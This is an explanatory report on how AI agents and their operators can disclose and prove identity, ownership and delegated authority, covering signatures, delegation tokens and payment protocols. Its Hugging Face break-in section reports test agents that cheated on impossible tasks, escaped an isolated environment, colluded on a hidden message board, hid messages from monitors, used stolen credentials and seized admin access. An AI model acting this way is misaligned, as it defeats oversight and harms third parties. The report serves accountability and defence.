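# What AI agents and their operators should disclose about identity, ownership and capabilities

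## What is there to disclose about an AI agent, and to whom?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, with only occasional human direction. People and companies now use agents to shop, book travel, negotiate and pass work to other agents over the internet. The people and systems that agents contact often cannot tell what they are dealing with, who runs it or whom it acts for. Disclosure means stating what the agent is, who runs it, whom it acts for, what it is allowed to do and what it is capable of doing.

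A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, fill in the passenger form and pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop in which the model plans its next step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats.

Inside one company, disclosure is mostly bookkeeping, because the company runs every agent and can look up whatever it wants to know. Disclosure gets harder when agents deal with agents from outside the company. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that share a single owner, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules (in a marketplace, for instance), and agents on the open internet, where nobody vouches for an unfamiliar agent. When they consulted firms in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately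 connected agents to one another, but consumers' own agents had started to appear as "users" of the firms' customer services. Yang, in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, describes a venture capitalist who asked Instinct, a popular consumer agent, to look up hotels on Booking.com. The agent also offered to fill in the booking form.

### The parties

In an invented example, Ana wants to fly from Lisbon to Vienna and will pay up to €400. She gives the job to an AI travel agent that a company, Operator X, runs on another firm's model. The agent asks a second agent, which belongs to a different company, to compare prices. The first agent then chooses a fare and books it on the airline's website with Ana's card.

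The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent software, so there may be two developers here. The operator, here Operator X, is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can stop it. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, in this case Ana, who is also the user because she is an individual customer. A counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with, here the airline's website, the second agent, or the clerk who opens the agent's email when the booking goes wrong.

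One organisation can fill several of these roles, or different parties can fill them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call the operator a "deployer" and give the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's models into its own products without having developed them. Somebody who runs an agent on a laptop at home is both operator and principal, so there is no company in between to hold records. The second agent takes its instructions from Ana's agent, but any authority it has must come from Ana by delegation, which is the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another.

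### What an agent could disclose

For Ana's agent, the facts that somebody might want are these:

- that an AI is filling in the form, and not Ana;
- which software it is, and which running copy of that software;
- who built it, who runs it and whom it serves;
- what authority it holds: to buy one return ticket to Vienna, for at most €400;
- what it can do: search, compare, pay, hand work to other agents;
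- what governing policy binds it, meaning the rules that its developer, operator or principal has set for its conduct (never to buy a non-refundable fare without asking Ana, say);
- how it has behaved before: completed bookings, complaints, incidents.

Agents often fail to disclose even that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, found 21 with no documented practice of disclosing this by default, though some of them may do so without documenting it. The survey's evidence from web traffic is stronger. Six products presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only seven published the stable identifying strings and network addresses that a site could use to check a visitor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a person who receives an email that an agent sent for its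 user, and who may have no idea that an AI is involved.

The difference between an agent's software and an instance, one running copy of it, is important. When Ana books her ticket, Operator X may be running thousands of copies of the same software, each with its own customer, budget and history. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tie an instance to a user and a history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. They point out that two instances of one system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because one has malfunctioned or an attacker has hijacked it. They compare instances to aircraft. Much of what an inspector wants to know holds for every Boeing 747, but a tail number identifies one particular 747 with its own maintenance record. An agent identifier, a label that lets others recognise an agent or instance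 and look up facts about it, would likewise identify the copy buying Ana's ticket.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a finer distinction between the trained model, the agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), the process now running on some machine, and the authority that a principal has delegated. People can easily establish a fact at one of these levels and then rely on it at another. A safety test of the model, for example, proves little about an agent whose operator has since rewritten its instructions. Many organisations could not identify a running instance if asked. In a survey the paper cites, 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, which by themselves cannot distinguish one agent from another.

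The question of level also applies to past behaviour, because incidents can be linked to an instance, a version of the software or a user. If Ana's agent started up this morning, it has no record of its own, so the useful history is that of the software or of Operator X. A history linked to the user is information about Ana herself, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that such information could lead to a harmful ranking of users and unfairly shut some of them out of services.

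Ability and authority also need separate entries. The agent may be technically able to spend whatever Ana's card allows, but she has permitted it to spend only €400. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes the same distinction in its proposal for what a firm should check before relying on an agent that can move money. The firm would find out who operates the agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, which software version it runs, how much it may transfer, and how somebody can revoke that permission. The firm would also keep monitoring the agent, since it can change its tools or underlying model after the check.

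### Who it is and what it may do

Authentication checks that an agent is the one it claims to be, and authorization establishes what it is permitted to do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written in December after a meeting of the body that sets the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) argues that people confuse the two and so ask for the wrong information. Knowing which software has made a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Even if the airline has confirmed that it is dealing with Operator X's travel agent, it doesn't know whether Ana asked for a flight, on which dates or at what price.

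Conversely, a service can establish that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it, and this matters more for privacy. An usher, for example, can check a theatre ticket without asking the holder's name. For an agent, the equivalent might be a delegation token, a signed digital record of what the agent may do. The airline needs Ana's name when it issues her ticket, because it has to know who is flying. During the price comparison, though, the second agent needs only a route, some dates and perhaps proof that a real customer is behind the request. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should generally identify themselves and their principals to the sites they use. They make an exception for content that a person could have visited anonymously, where the agent should by default show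 that it is authorized without naming the person.

A link between an agent and a legal person does not have to be public either. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it when needed, for instance in legal proceedings, much as internet providers release subscriber details in a criminal investigation.

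In practice, agents often act in ways that nobody can distinguish from their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. If Ana's agent logs in with her password, it looks to the airline as though Ana has logged in. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, April 2026), a workshop paper, explains that nobody can then separate her actions from the agent's in the logs, and that the agent inherits all her permissions, however narrow its task. An agent sent to buy one ticket could presumably also cancel another.

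### Assertion and verification

An agent can state any of the facts on the list without proof. It can say that it belongs to Operator X and acts for Ana, but an impostor can say the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, expects that an AI seeking to evade accountability may lie about its identity or present fraudulent credentials. A duty to disclose offers little protection against such deception. *AI Agents Under EU Law* observes that if an attacker can fake an agent's identity, the person affected cannot even determine which system they are dealing with.

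The airline can rely on the assertion if it meets four conditions listed by Chan, Kolt and colleagues. The information must arrive unaltered, the named author must have written it, it must belong to this instance of the agent and no other, and the recipient must have reason to trust the author. Digital signatures and related techniques can deal with the first three, but the fourth remains a judgment about people and institutions. An attestation is a signed statement, by a third party or by hardware, that a claim about an agent is true. A recipient who relies on one must decide whether to trust the attester instead of the claim's author.

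Information can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Chan, Kolt and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had not updated the document that describes GPT-4, although it had released new versions of the system over the year after its launch. Even a genuine link to that document would have led to outdated information.

Some of these facts are also harder to check than others. Ana can sign her permission so that others can verify it. To check an ability, the reader needs a test or an agent card (a machine-readable file where an agent lists its provider and skills) from someone they trust. Nobody can check future conduct in advance. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that proves what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

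Verifying agents also costs money. *How to Count AIs* mentions the technical work, the delay to each transaction and the business lost from agents that will not identify themselves. It expects some counterparties to prefer not to check closely. An airline, for example, may accept an unverified agent as long as the card payment clears.

### Four audiences

Chan, Kolt and colleagues distinguish parties that receive an agent's identifier while dealing with the agent from those, such as auditors and regulators, that get it in other ways. This distinction is useful but a little coarse. A card network takes part in Ana's purchase without having chosen to deal with her agent, and its concerns differ from the airline's. The general public also differs from a regulator, which has legal powers.

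The counterparty has to decide whether to deal with the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what a business does not know when it accepts a customer's unregistered agent. Besides who the customer is, the business does not know whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority extends, or whether this is the same agent that the customer set up.

Intermediaries have begun working on how to identify agents. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, warned that financial firms, which already check who their clients are under "know your customer" rules, must now prepare to know their clients' agents too. The same month, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint effort towards common standards for identifying and verifying agents that make purchases, with each company keeping its own risk controls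 (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026).

An auditor or a court reviewing an agent's actions afterwards needs a record of them. If the second agent returned a wrong price and Ana's agent acted on it, somebody has to reconstruct the chain of events across two companies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, creates records of what each participant was shown, for use when a buyer disputes a transaction. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that these records do not help a buyer whose agent has bought something without approval.

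The public, including journalists, researchers and Operator X's future customers, needs the least detail about any one purchase. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that summary statistics drawn from agent identifiers could show how widely agents operate in high-risk settings.

| Audience | What it needs to know about Ana's agent | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty (the airline) | That the agent is genuine and has authority for this ticket; the passenger's name at booking | Ana's €400 limit; her other searches |
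| Intermediary (the card network) | That the cardholder approved a payment of this size by this agent | Why Ana is travelling; the fares she turned down |
| Auditor or court | Ana's instructions, the instance, what each agent sent and received, the legal names of the operators | Ana's trips that have no bearing on the dispute |
| The public | Who runs such agents, under what policy and with what record of incidents | Anything about Ana |

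The airline's row depends on selective disclosure, which means proving one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. The airline learns that the fare is within Ana's limit, but not what the limit is. How much any audience should learn also depends on the risk of the activity. Under Chan, Ezell and colleagues' proposal, an agent trading securities would disclose more than one comparing fares. Neither measure stops recipients from sharing what they learn, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that this is difficult to prevent once somebody has a user's identity.

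### What disclosure costs

When an agent identifies itself, a website can use that information to block it. Pattison and colleagues describe platforms that block agents or degrade their access, often secretly, and make little distinction between malicious bots and agents sent by customers. If Ana's agent identifies itself and the airline's site refuses it, she loses the booking, while an agent posing as a Chrome browser may get through.

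Ana can also lose privacy, even if nobody publishes her name. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Each service might hold one of these details, but an identifier that stays the same across services would let somebody combine them.

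Others can exploit what an agent reveals. An airline that learns of Ana's €400 limit has little reason to offer her a seat at €310. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that leaked activity logs tied to agent identifiers could help attackers pick out valuable targets. They also warn that attackers could learn where to plant hidden instructions for an agent by finding out which websites it often uses.

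## What goes wrong when nobody can tell whose agent is acting?

Suppose Ana's agent develops a fault and sends the airline's website the same request thousands of times. The airline can block the network address the requests come from, but it can't warn Operator X, because it doesn't know that Operator X runs the agent. Operator X could stop the agent at once, but may not know anything is wrong. After one airline blocks it, the agent can start sending the same requests to another.

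Chan, Kolt and colleagues use a similar case to argue for agent identifiers. An agent that gathers recommendations from many services starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites. Each service has received the agent's identifier, so each can report the fault. The operator receives several reports about the same instance, investigates and shuts it down. Without an identifier, a service could still revoke the access key it had issued to the agent, but other services couldn't use that key to recognise the agent.

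### What identifiers are meant to do

The faulty agent's operator would like to help, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't want to be found. This user starts an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several operators, to make the calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an identifier that links to the agent that created it, and the company stores the identifier with the call record. When victims complain, the police can use the identifier to trace the call to the sub-agent, then to the original agent and its user.

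According to the paper, identifiers might only save the police time, since they could already ask internet providers to trace network addresses. The scammer could also choose operators that issue no identifiers, or run the agents on their own machines. To prevent this, the telephone company would have to refuse service to any agent without an identifier.

An identifier leads to a responsible person only if somebody has connected the two. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. Binding gives the other side somebody to pursue. Chan and colleagues expect this to make people more willing to deal with agents, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps. Binding could also help show that an agent made a contract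 on behalf of a particular principal, which the airline would want to do if Ana denied ordering her ticket. It doesn't settle who is to blame, since an employee who used an agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer might each bear some responsibility.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) extends the argument to public policy. Regulators need to see what agents do in order to judge whether their rules work, and without that visibility consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks. Agents should be easier to oversee than human representatives in one respect, because developers can build them to record their own activity automatically. But outsiders can use such a record only if they know whom to ask for it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore propose identifiers alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. Monitoring in real time might let somebody intervene before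 harm is done.

Identifiers can also do harm. The more people rely on them, the more likely they are to accuse the wrong person if an attacker's agent can pass as somebody else's. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed, and they advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive. Users could also lend their identifiers, or pass on what they get by using them, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

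### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They took credentials and copied four private code repositories. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on July 16. By then the company had used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruders had touched and which of their actions were decoys. It knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack from many short-lived computing environments, but it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

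OpenAI was running the agents. It had been using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR, an evaluation group, investigated partly on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test's automated scorer worked.

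OpenAI found out partly by luck that its agents were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.) On July 19 an internal alarm flagged odd activity in the test environment, but nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

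Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's own evidence also contained the network name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

### What an identifier would have added

If the intruders had carried an identifier naming their operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed them. An early call might not have made much difference to Hugging Face, which stopped the attack by itself, but OpenAI had more to gain. On July 19, agents in a separate test found a signing key left over from the earlier activity, used it to regain administrator access and took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines. A call a few days earlier would have given OpenAI a reason to halt the tests before that happened.

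An identifier could also have shown that the whole swarm had one source, but the links in the scam-call example would not have been enough, because they connect an agent with the sub-agents it creates. OpenAI had launched these agents in separate runs, and they found one another afterwards, so investigators would have needed a label for the operator or the test.

If Hugging Face had learned only OpenAI's name, it would still not have known whether OpenAI had ordered the attack, and it might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had.

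The agents did have names, which they chose themselves and used to hand out work. METR calls one of the main coordinators PHASEONE[big], redacting part of the name. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to it. But these names were of little use to anyone outside the message board. METR's investigators, who had the transcripts, at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.

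### Why the agents carried no identifier

OpenAI didn't intend these agents to contact outsiders, so it had little reason to give them an identifier that outsiders could read. Even inside OpenAI, the agents were hard to tell apart by their logins, because until early July many of the test environments shared one credential for the server that supplied them with software packages.

Even if OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to all approved outgoing traffic, the agents' requests would not have carried it, because they didn't use the approved route. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the package server, then sent requests through other companies' services, including a tool that takes screenshots of websites. In a July 28 update, OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another to store data.

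At Hugging Face the agents used real people's credentials. One agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the others. Anyone who tried to identify the intruder from the account names would have been led to users whose only mistake was letting a credential leak. This is very close to the false accusation that Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn about. Stolen credentials also limit what a service can achieve by demanding identifiers from agents, because an agent that logs in with one may look like the person it was stolen from.

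*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners without asking the agents to identify themselves. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's vendor then searches its records for the text, and a match leads to the owner. Nobody has to register agents in advance or expose their owners' identities all the time. In tests on real agents, canaries made of distinctive wording worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For owners who try to evade detection, the paper offers canaries that depend on meaning and so survive paraphrasing. An owner who filters out or corrupts the text containing these canaries also makes the agent worse at its task.

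Hugging Face could perhaps have used this method, but it would have had to work out which vendors to ask and get each one to cooperate. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, there may be no vendor with records to search.

### When the operator already knows

OpenAI missed an earlier chance to stop the agents, but not because of a missing identifier. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, its staff investigated an alert about suspicious network activity, traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

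*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar imbalance across the field. It calls infrastructure for identifying agents increasingly important, but finds that the means of detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, monitoring would have done more than an identifier to prevent this break-in. But only OpenAI could have monitored the agents this way, and an identifier would still have been useful to Hugging Face.

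Knowing who operated an agent also matters after an incident. By the end of July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were questioning how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its testing environments. They could not have directed those questions at anyone until the agents' operator was known.

### One party behind many agents

Anonymity also makes it hard to tell how many parties are involved. Suppose the airline offers 200 cheap seats to Vienna, one per customer, and a ticket reseller sends 200 agents to buy them. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many to gain influence or evade limits. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention the threat such attacks pose to online voting, and describe a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

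Agent identifiers alone would not protect the airline. The reseller could obtain a genuine identifier for each of its 200 agents, and the airline still wouldn't know that they all act for one customer. A limit of one seat per operator wouldn't work either, because Operator X may be serving thousands of people, and Ana would lose her seat if another of its customers booked first. The airline has to apply the limit to each principal.

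The airline can do this without knowing every principal's name. Identity binding can show that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who it is. To enforce its limit, the airline would also need to know that no two agents were acting for the same person. Chan, Kolt and colleagues mention "proof of personhood", a technique for showing that somebody is a unique human without revealing which one. It verifies people rather than AI systems, so it would have to accompany an agent identifier.

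Parties that appear to be separate may also be working together. If the company behind the price-comparison agent also sells tickets, Ana's agent may be taking advice from an undisclosed seller. Disclosing who owns the comparison agent would reveal the conflict of interest, but it would reveal less about two unrelated airlines whose sales agents had secretly agreed to keep fares high. Identifiers would help an investigator find the agents and ask for their records, though the agreement might not be obvious from those records.

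Reid and colleagues include this sort of hidden coordination among the failures they examine, and describe agents that evade monitoring through steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The OpenAI agents did something similar in July when they wrote messages into folder names on the package server. Some of them also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. A reviewer who looked at only one such agent might see just a failed test.

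In that case, all the agents belonged to one company, which could eventually collect and compare their transcripts and messages. Reid and colleagues stress that this becomes harder when agents belong to different organisations, because a failure can arise between agents that no single organisation controls. The open internet has no central authority to collect the records. Reid and colleagues also say that their proposed controls depend on missing infrastructure, including standards for agent identity.

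### Who bears the cost

When Ana's agent runs on Operator X's servers, the airline can see that requests to its website come from those servers, but not that they are Ana's. Cloudflare, a company that handles and filters traffic for websites, argues in a position paper published on November 5 that this leaves websites to pay for problems they can't trace to anyone (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The paper's 14 problems include purchases that customers later dispute, and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the advertisements. Websites' usual methods of stopping fraud and recognising loyal customers are designed for people who visit in person.

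Suppose that one of Operator X's customers buys tickets with stolen cards. If the airline can't tell that customer's requests from Ana's, it can accept the losses or block everyone who uses Operator X. Cloudflare now lets its customers act against a single account behind a shared agent. It argues that websites could once turn away traffic from intermediaries such as VPNs, and that this approach will stop working when agents account for most visits. It doesn't say what share of traffic agents make up now or when they might become the majority.

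Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument. The same paper presents three controls that Cloudflare's customers could start using that week, and the company benefits if websites decide they need help managing agents. That is a good reason to be cautious about its forecast of agent traffic. The problem with shared agents is real regardless, because it arises whenever many customers' requests come from the same servers and nothing distinguishes them. Ana also has her own reason to want some disclosure, because if the airline can't tell Operator X's customers apart, it may turn her away for something another customer did.

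## How does an agent prove what it is and who sent it?

Whenever a program requests a web page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text with the program's name and version. Websites use these names to block some visitors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sites that ban "GPTBot", the name OpenAI's crawler sends.

The string doesn't prove who sent it, because any program can send any text. A scraper can claim to be Chrome, and an impostor can claim to be Operator X's travel agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even an honest operator may have a reason to use a browser's name. If Ana's agent runs inside Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, it may have to send Chromium's name for pages to display properly, even though Operator X would be happy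 for the airline to recognise the agent.

Network addresses are harder to fake. Operator X can publish a list of the addresses its agents use, and the airline can check visitors against it. But operators often rent servers from cloud companies, which own the addresses, so little connects an address on the list to the operator. Buying its own block of addresses would be expensive and take specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use. Operator X could instead agree on a password with each website, but it couldn't do this with every site on the web, and a password becomes harder to change as more sites hold it.

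### Signing each request

Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) set out a stronger method, Web Bot Auth, which uses public-key signatures. An operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. Its software signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

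When Ana's agent visits the airline's website, the method works as follows:

1. Operator X has already published its public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs the airline's host name, the address of the key file, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature with its request, along with a list of what it signed and the address of the key file.
3. The airline's server fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy.
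4. The server checks the signature against the public key and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.

The airline can now recognise Operator X from one visit to the next, even if the agent's network address changes, and can admit, slow down or block its traffic. Operator X can also replace its key and still be recognised, because the airline identifies it by the address of the file, not the key in it.

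But the airline still doesn't know who Operator X is. Every proof of identity rests on a trust anchor, something the checker must already trust. In Web Bot Auth, the anchor is control of a domain. Anyone can register a domain, so an operator with a bad record can abandon one and start again with another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the method for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

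The draft requires the agent to sign the name of the website, but not the page address or the contents of a form. If somebody captures the agent's request for a list of fares, they can attach the same signature to a different request to the same airline, such as a booking, until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the page address and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the form's contents. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory digest would stop agents from sending data as they produce it.

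If a thief steals Operator X's private key, the only remedy is to remove the matching public key from the file. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately, so a website that saved a copy of the file will accept the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

A website can also identify the wrong operator if it looks up a key without checking which address the key came from. Suppose an impostor publishes a key on its own domain, and the airline saves it. The impostor then signs a request with that key but gives the address of Operator X's file. The airline's server finds the saved key, accepts the signature and records the visitor as Operator X. Operator X has no way to notice, since the server never fetched its file. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the key and the address together.

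Web Bot Auth usually identifies a service, not an individual agent instance. If Operator X signed for all its customers with one key, the airline couldn't tell Ana's agent from one buying tickets with stolen cards. Giving each customer a separate key would let the airline tell them apart, but websites could then use the keys to track individuals, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person.

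Sometimes a company other than the agent's operator signs its requests. Many agents use a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers. Lee's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", a category Cloudflare created in August 2025 for agents that end users direct and whose remote browser or other infrastructure signs the requests. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two companies that provide remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. If Operator X rented its browsers from Browserbase, the airline might learn only that a Browserbase customer was visiting. Operators can avoid this by using their own signatures. For example, Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Cloudflare's shared browser service but has its own signature. Operators apply to join the directory and must comply with Cloudflare's policy, which gives Cloudflare some power over which agents its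 customers' websites recognise.

### Naming both Ana and her agent

Web Bot Auth doesn't show whether Ana asked for a ticket. Software usually gets permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password. When someone lets an application read their calendar, for instance, the application receives a token, a piece of data it presents with each request to show what it may do.

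South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, to agents. Ana first logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other sites, and registers her agent there. The agent then carries three tokens:

- a user ID token, which describes Ana and is the same as in an ordinary login;
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can include facts about its software and limitations;
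- a delegation token, which Ana signs to authorise this agent to act for her.

The delegation token contains references to the other two, such as a digest of each, so a thief can't attach Ana's permission to a different agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether Ana has revoked it. The OpenID provider is the trust anchor, so an airline that doesn't trust it has no reason to accept the tokens.

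South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation explains how a single access token can distinguish Ana from her agent. One field, "sub", names the user who delegated the authority, and another, "act", names the agent using it. The airline's log can then show that Ana authorised the booking and that a particular instance of her agent made it.

The agent-ID token is only as informative as the registration behind it. South warns about "dynamic client registration", which lets any program register with a service automatically. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to outside tools, used it so that new software could join easily. This left many registered programs with no link to any developer or company. The operator can instead publish a description of its software at a web address it controls, much as it publishes its key for Web Bot Auth.

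Ana's instructions must also become rules that a computer can enforce. She might tell the agent, "Book me a return flight to Vienna, nothing over €400." South and colleagues argue that such an instruction is too imprecise to rely on for security, and that an attacker may get the model to ignore it. They suggest that a model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user reviews and approves. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so the spending limit holds even if somebody manipulates the agent. Ana could still approve a mistranslated rule if she doesn't read carefully.

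South expects people to start approving requests by reflex if an agent asks for approval at every step, and suggests that the system allow routine actions automatically and ask about unusual ones. If the cheapest fare came to €430, Ana's phone could show her the price and ask for permission while the agent kept searching.

### From Ana to the airline

Suppose Ana's agent finds a suitable €310 fare with the second agent's help. The table shows what each token might contain. The values are invented, but they follow the principle that authority should shrink at each hand-over.

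| Hand-over | Whom the token names | What it permits | Spending limit | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her agent | Ana and this instance of Operator X's agent | Search for and book one return ticket to Vienna on her dates; delegate searches only | €400 | 12 hours |
| Her agent to the comparison agent | The comparison agent, with a one-off reference number in place of Ana's name | Look up fares for that route and those dates; no further delegation | €0 | 15 minutes |
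| Her agent to the payment service | Ana's account with the service, and her agent | Make one payment to this airline | €310 | 5 minutes |
| Her agent to the airline | Ana, as the passenger, and her agent | Book the chosen flight once | €310 | 5 minutes |

The payment service would need to know about the €400 limit to enforce it. An attacker who took over the comparison agent could use its token only to look up fares to Vienna, and only for 15 minutes.

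Ana's agent should also check the comparison agent's identity, because an impostor could return false prices. South and colleagues give the similar example of a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer's agent. An impostor could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. The genuine comparison agent could also return false prices, and an identity check wouldn't reveal that.

Ana's agent can get a narrower token for the comparison agent in two ways. It can ask a central authorization server to exchange its own token for a weaker one, which lets the server control every hand-over but adds a delay. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder of a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. South describes both and points out that the second makes revocation harder. If Ana cancels her agent's permission, there is no immediate way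 to revoke the tokens it has already passed on. Short expiry times and limits on how many times a token can be used help. The OpenID Foundation is also developing the Shared Signals Framework, a way for services to notify one another of revocations.

The chain is harder to check when it crosses from one company to another. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual IETF proposal, not an agreed standard, explains that the usual tokens have a fixed list of permissions and no built-in way to show that each hand-over narrowed them. Often, only the company that issued a token enforces the rule that later permissions can't exceed earlier ones. An outsider has to trust the issuer and may have no agreement with it. In Ana's case, the airline would have to rely on tokens from a provider that Operator X chose.

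Attackers can also steal tokens. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used real users' credentials in a similar way. A safer design ties the token to a private key, so an attacker needs the key too. South notes that FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking and other high-risk uses, requires this.

All of this requires the airline to have an interface that accepts tokens. Many agents instead use the same pages as people, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and South observes that this bypasses the access controls companies have built for software. An ordinary booking form has nowhere to put a delegation token. With Web Bot Auth, the airline could tell that Operator X's agent was filling in the form, but it would need another way to learn about Ana's permission and its limits.

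### Payment networks

Card networks are well placed to help merchants verify agents, because they already have relationships with cardholders and merchants. In October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it had worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests so that the merchant can tell a trusted agent from a malicious bot. The merchant can also find out what the agent is there to do and whether its user already has an account. Mastercard was adding Web Bot Auth to its Agent Pay programme, and American Express also planned to use Web Bot Auth.

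In these schemes, the card network is the trust anchor. The airline may never have heard of Operator X, but it already relies on Visa to handle payments and may be willing to rely on it to recognise agents. But an agent outside the networks' programmes gains nothing from them, however well it behaves.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to show that Ana approved the purchase. As South describes it, Ana's initial instruction becomes an "intent mandate", and once the agent has found a flight, she signs a "cart mandate" for that purchase. If she has authorised the agent to buy without asking her again, it can create the cart mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes its own system for checking authority, explains that AP2 ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so nobody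 can reuse Ana's approval for a different purchase. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the checkout itself.

Another protocol, KYAPay, lets an agent sign up and pay in a single step at a shop where its user has no account. It does this by combining verified facts about identity with payment details in one token.

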